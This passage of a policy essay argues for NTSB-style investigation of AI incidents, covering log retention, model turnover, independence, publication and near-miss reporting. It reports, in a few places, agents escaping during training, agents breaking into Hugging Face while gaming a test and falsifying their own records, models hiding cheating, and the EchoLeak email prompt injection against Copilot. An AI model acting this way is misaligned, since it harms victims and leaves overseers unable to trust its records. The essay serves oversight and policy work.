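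### Can anyone see the accident?

When an airliner crashes, people outside the airline usually find out quickly. An AI incident can stay hidden until the company responsible notices it and decides to disclose it. The victim announced the Hugging Face break-in within days, but the earliest activity by Anthropic's models was not made public for months.

In a comment on *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay about reporting AI incidents, a reader named Justin Philip Flores describes how a cloud firewall caught an AI agent that had escaped during training at Alibaba. The team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, and identified its own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Flores says the team reported this as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press took months to notice. He contrasts this with aviation, where air traffic controllers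 can see an aircraft going astray without waiting for a report.

Some harms also don't happen at a particular moment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. No single conversation would have looked like an accident. A scheduled review, like the EPA's reviews of air pollution limits, would suit this kind of harm better than a team that investigates only after an accident.

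A legal duty to report would make discrete incidents more visible, but companies would need to know what to report. The definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega objects that the staff on duty may be unable to judge what is plausible, for instance if an attack involves a water plant and none of them knows how one works. His own test is clearer because the company does much of the thinking before release, although he accepts that some cases would still be difficult.

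A 24-hour reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does nothing about incidents it never discovers. The technology for finding them is fairly advanced. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control deployed AI models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But these methods work well only if the company running the model cooperates, so an investigator would also need reports from victims, cloud providers and employees.

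### What the recorders would have to keep

In principle, AI investigators could have better evidence than the NTSB. A computer can store everything an agent read, wrote and did. If the developer has kept the model, investigators can also run it again in the same situation, which they can't do with a crashed aircraft.

Ezell and colleagues set out what investigators would need:

- a log of the agent's instructions, the outside material it read, its written reasoning and its actions
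- the exact version of the model, its settings and a history of recent changes
- details of the tools it used, including any errors and the state of each tool before and after

Researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders couldn't tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two failures might need different remedies, and the logs and the model's written reasoning could help show which had occurred.

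Companies don't always keep these records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. A business that learns in June that its AI agent leaked data in April might have nothing left to examine. The two-hour cockpit recorder had the same weakness, since it could record over the relevant audio before investigators retrieved it.

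Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if someone needs to investigate. Companies could also keep logs longer when an agent handles money or sees dangerous information. But these logs contain people's private requests, and Ansari points out that monitoring each use of a model intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring its training. The pilots' union had a similar worry about 25-hour recorders. A legal order to preserve logs after an incident would be less intrusive than storing everything for years, though it wouldn't help if the company had already deleted them.

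Investigators also need the model itself, which METR and Redwood's researchers didn't have. A rule could let a company take a dangerous model out of service but require it to keep a secure copy for investigators.

Even complete records can mislead. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified entries in their own records. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which developers penalised models for writing about cheating, and some models then hid the cheating instead of stopping. If a board recommended that kind of training after one incident, investigators could lose evidence they would need after the next.

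### Seven leaders in a year

The NTSB's findings are useful because aircraft stay in service for decades and similar failures recur. An inspection that catches cracked engine disks can protect many later flights. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than aircraft of the same type, so they usually share the same flaws. But developers replace models much faster than airlines replace aircraft.

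The board approved its final report on the Washington collision 363 days after the accident. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model on its capabilities index stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model could change about seven times before such a report appeared.

This comparison is rough because a median doesn't show how long the longest leads lasted, and people may keep using a model for months after another overtakes it. Still, by the time a year-long investigation of a leading model ended, its developer would probably be selling a newer one.

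In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with outside reviews of AI companies. Some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want reviewers to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. Reviewers could examine things that change more slowly, such as management and safety culture, less often.

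An accident board could divide its findings in the same way. A finding that a particular trick gets past a safety filter may be out of date in a month, but one about why OpenAI's on-call team saw no need to stop its agents' test in June 2026 could still be useful several models later.

Some failures also recur in new models. Ezell and colleagues mention an earlier test in which an OpenAI agent planned, in its written reasoning, to cheat by skipping checks on its code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to get around a test instead of doing the task as intended, and the results were far more serious. A good report on the earlier case might still have been useful a year later.

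Investigators would need enough detail to tell which failures were alike. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes of the same automated vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A simple database could list both as collisions with the same technical cause, but preventing them would require different changes.

A board could also publish its findings in stages. The NTSB made its first urgent recommendations on the Washington collision after 41 days, and METR and Redwood published their report about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Both took less time than the median leader stays at the top of Epoch's index. But the remedy in Washington, closing a dangerous helicopter route, was unusually obvious, and an AI board might not have a remedy ready so soon.

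### Experts with a stake

Many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it. The NTSB handles the same problem through the party system, which works best when the parties have opposing interests.

An AI investigation would often have fewer parties with reason to question the developer's account. But Hugging Face would have had good reason to question OpenAI's account of the break-in, so victims could be useful parties to an investigation. A cloud provider could contribute its own records. Rival developers would have the most relevant skills, but they could gain customers from a harsh finding. A Google executive stood aside from the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into Microsoft for a similar reason.

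Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to make outside experts more independent. Reviewers would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between reviewing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would prevent companies from seeking out friendly reviewers, and organisations could work together when none had all the necessary skills.

They also rank outside reviews on four levels by how much confidence each justifies. At the lower levels, reviewers rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the highest level, reviewers could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can do this yet. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they may benefit if such reviews become common. However, their low ranking of current practice doesn't make their own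 work look good.

Subpoena power would give a public board better access than METR had, but not skilled staff. Ezell and colleagues warn that the regulators most likely to see confidential data may lack the expertise to analyse it. A small permanent staff could run investigations and call on company engineers under rules like the NTSB's. The Chemical Safety Board's small budget suggests this need not cost much, although AI specialists might be more expensive.

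### Who would act on the advice?

A board that can only make recommendations needs somebody to carry them out. The FAA can require equipment on every airliner, but no American agency has comparable authority over frontier models. An AI board would therefore often have to address its recommendations to the company it had criticised.

Companies sometimes act without being ordered to, as Microsoft and De Havilland Canada did, but Tesla gave the NTSB no formal response for more than two years. A board without a regulator behind it could probably persuade companies that worry about their customers or their reputation, but would have little effect on the rest.

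Shneiderman's team of specialists would partly solve this, because it would join agencies that can already act. For example, it could help NHTSA after a crash involving an automated car. It would be less useful when the fault lay in a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and software companies all used, since no single agency would be responsible for it.

Ortega solves the problem by letting the investigating agency order changes, but this removes the separation between investigating and regulating, and the agency would be judging its own rules. His example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does both. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it placed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. A combined agency can therefore learn from an accident, at least after one that drew national attention.

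Europe has a regulator, the AI Office, but no separate investigator to judge whether the regulator's own rules were adequate.

A board's advice could have some force even without a new regulator. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require outside reviews when they buy AI for sensitive work, and a buyer could also ask whether a company had acted on a board's recommendations. Congress could require developers to answer each recommendation in public, as the Secretary of Transportation must.

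Public refusals matter only if people are paying attention, as they have been since the Hugging Face attack. People are likely to pay less attention to harms that affect one person at a time, such as an unfair loan decision, just as they do with private plane crashes. An AI board could copy the NTSB's public status labels, which keep a refusal visible after news coverage ends.

### What could a board publish?

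The NTSB makes most of its evidence public. An AI board couldn't always do the same, because a full account of how an agent broke into a computer could help someone repeat the attack. The evidence might also include customers' private messages or a company's trade secrets.

The NTSB's model allows some secrecy, since the board publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but never the audio. Brundage and colleagues propose that reviewers give the full report to the company's directors and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version. A few reviewers could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices.

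Who decides what to remove from a report matters more than how much they remove. OpenAI could decide what to remove from most of METR and Redwood's report. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID essay, argues that a company should be able to correct errors and point out specific dangers, but shouldn't be the sole judge of what is safe to publish. He wants any exceptions narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time.

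Secrecy would do more damage to a board like the NTSB than to Ortega's agency, which could order changes based on a secret report. A board without that power has to convince Congress, customers and journalists, who can't pressure a company over a finding they haven't seen. It could therefore agree to withhold the technical details of an attack, but it would lose much of its influence if it also withheld who had ignored the warnings.

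### Near misses, and what NASA does with them

Accident investigation begins after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable when an accident kills 67 people and the lessons protect millions of later passengers, but not if the first serious accident could kill many thousands, as Ortega fears an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack might.

One reply is to investigate warnings as well as disasters. Ortega points out that nuclear plants already have to report warnings. In 2024, for example, a plant's operator reported an eight-hour outage of a secondary containment system, which helps keep radiation in if the reactor core melts, even though nothing suggested that a meltdown was likely.

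OpenAI also had a warning, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had required the company to report near misses, outsiders could have asked about the problem in June.

This is a good argument for investigating near misses, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Some catastrophes may have no recognisable warning, and people can respond too weakly to the warnings they get, as they did with the DC-10's cargo door. An investigation board would therefore have to work alongside pre-release safety tests and somebody with the power to stop a dangerous system.

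Aviation has a separate system for small failures that nobody else may notice. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Accascina once used it to report that he had flown briefly into restricted airspace near a busy airport. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out.

He reported his mistake to NASA, which had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the matter. NASA protected his identity, and he received limited immunity for an unintentional violation because he reported it promptly. Individual reports stay confidential, but anyone can read the system's database and its safety bulletins.

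The Washington collision also involved a blocked radio call. Reports like Accascina's can identify a hazard long before it contributes to a disaster, but they don't make anyone remove it.

SAFE, a proposed working group, would bring parts of the NTSB's model to AI. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a draft. The alliance behind the proposal has more than 100 members, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Members would share information about security incidents by set deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, and SAFE would look for patterns and publish recommendations.

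| | NASA's system | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A public agency that doesn't regulate aviation | Participating organisations; governments may only observe |
| Typical report | A pilot's own mistake or a hazard | A security incident at a member organisation |
| Protection | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Confidential sharing, but no formal legal protection |
| Who learns from it | Anyone can read the database and bulletins | Members first; publication subject to safety considerations |

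Accascina thinks SAFE's main weakness is that it has no public host. He accepts that industry can build such a system faster, but worries that the founding companies will decide what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say. Croxton and colleagues would put their hub at NIST, a federal agency that sets technical standards but doesn't enforce them, so it could play a role much like NASA's.

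Companies may also have too little reason to report. Limited immunity is valuable to a pilot because the FAA could otherwise fine him or take action against his licence. American AI companies face fewer penalties, so the government has less to waive. Flores thinks it would be hard to win support for offering them immunity after the summer's break-ins. Supporters of SAFE are relying on the habit of sharing information in computer security. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes an Nvidia executive as saying there had been "very little pushback", but supporting a draft is easier than reporting an embarrassing failure to competitors.

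NASA's system also accepts reports from individuals, so a pilot doesn't need the airline's permission to file one. An engineer who sees an alert at an AI company might have nowhere to send it if only member organisations can report. Croxton and colleagues would let employees and the public use their hub, let only its staff see their names, and protect employees from retaliation. Those who report would also get better access to the hub's data, which might attract companies that don't need immunity.

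Markey's bill would create a voluntary, anonymised system for organisations and individuals to report near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also create a board that can subpoena witnesses. In aviation, NASA receives the confidential reports and the NTSB issues the subpoenas. An engineer deciding whether to admit a mistake would probably trust a reporting system more if it were separate from the investigators.
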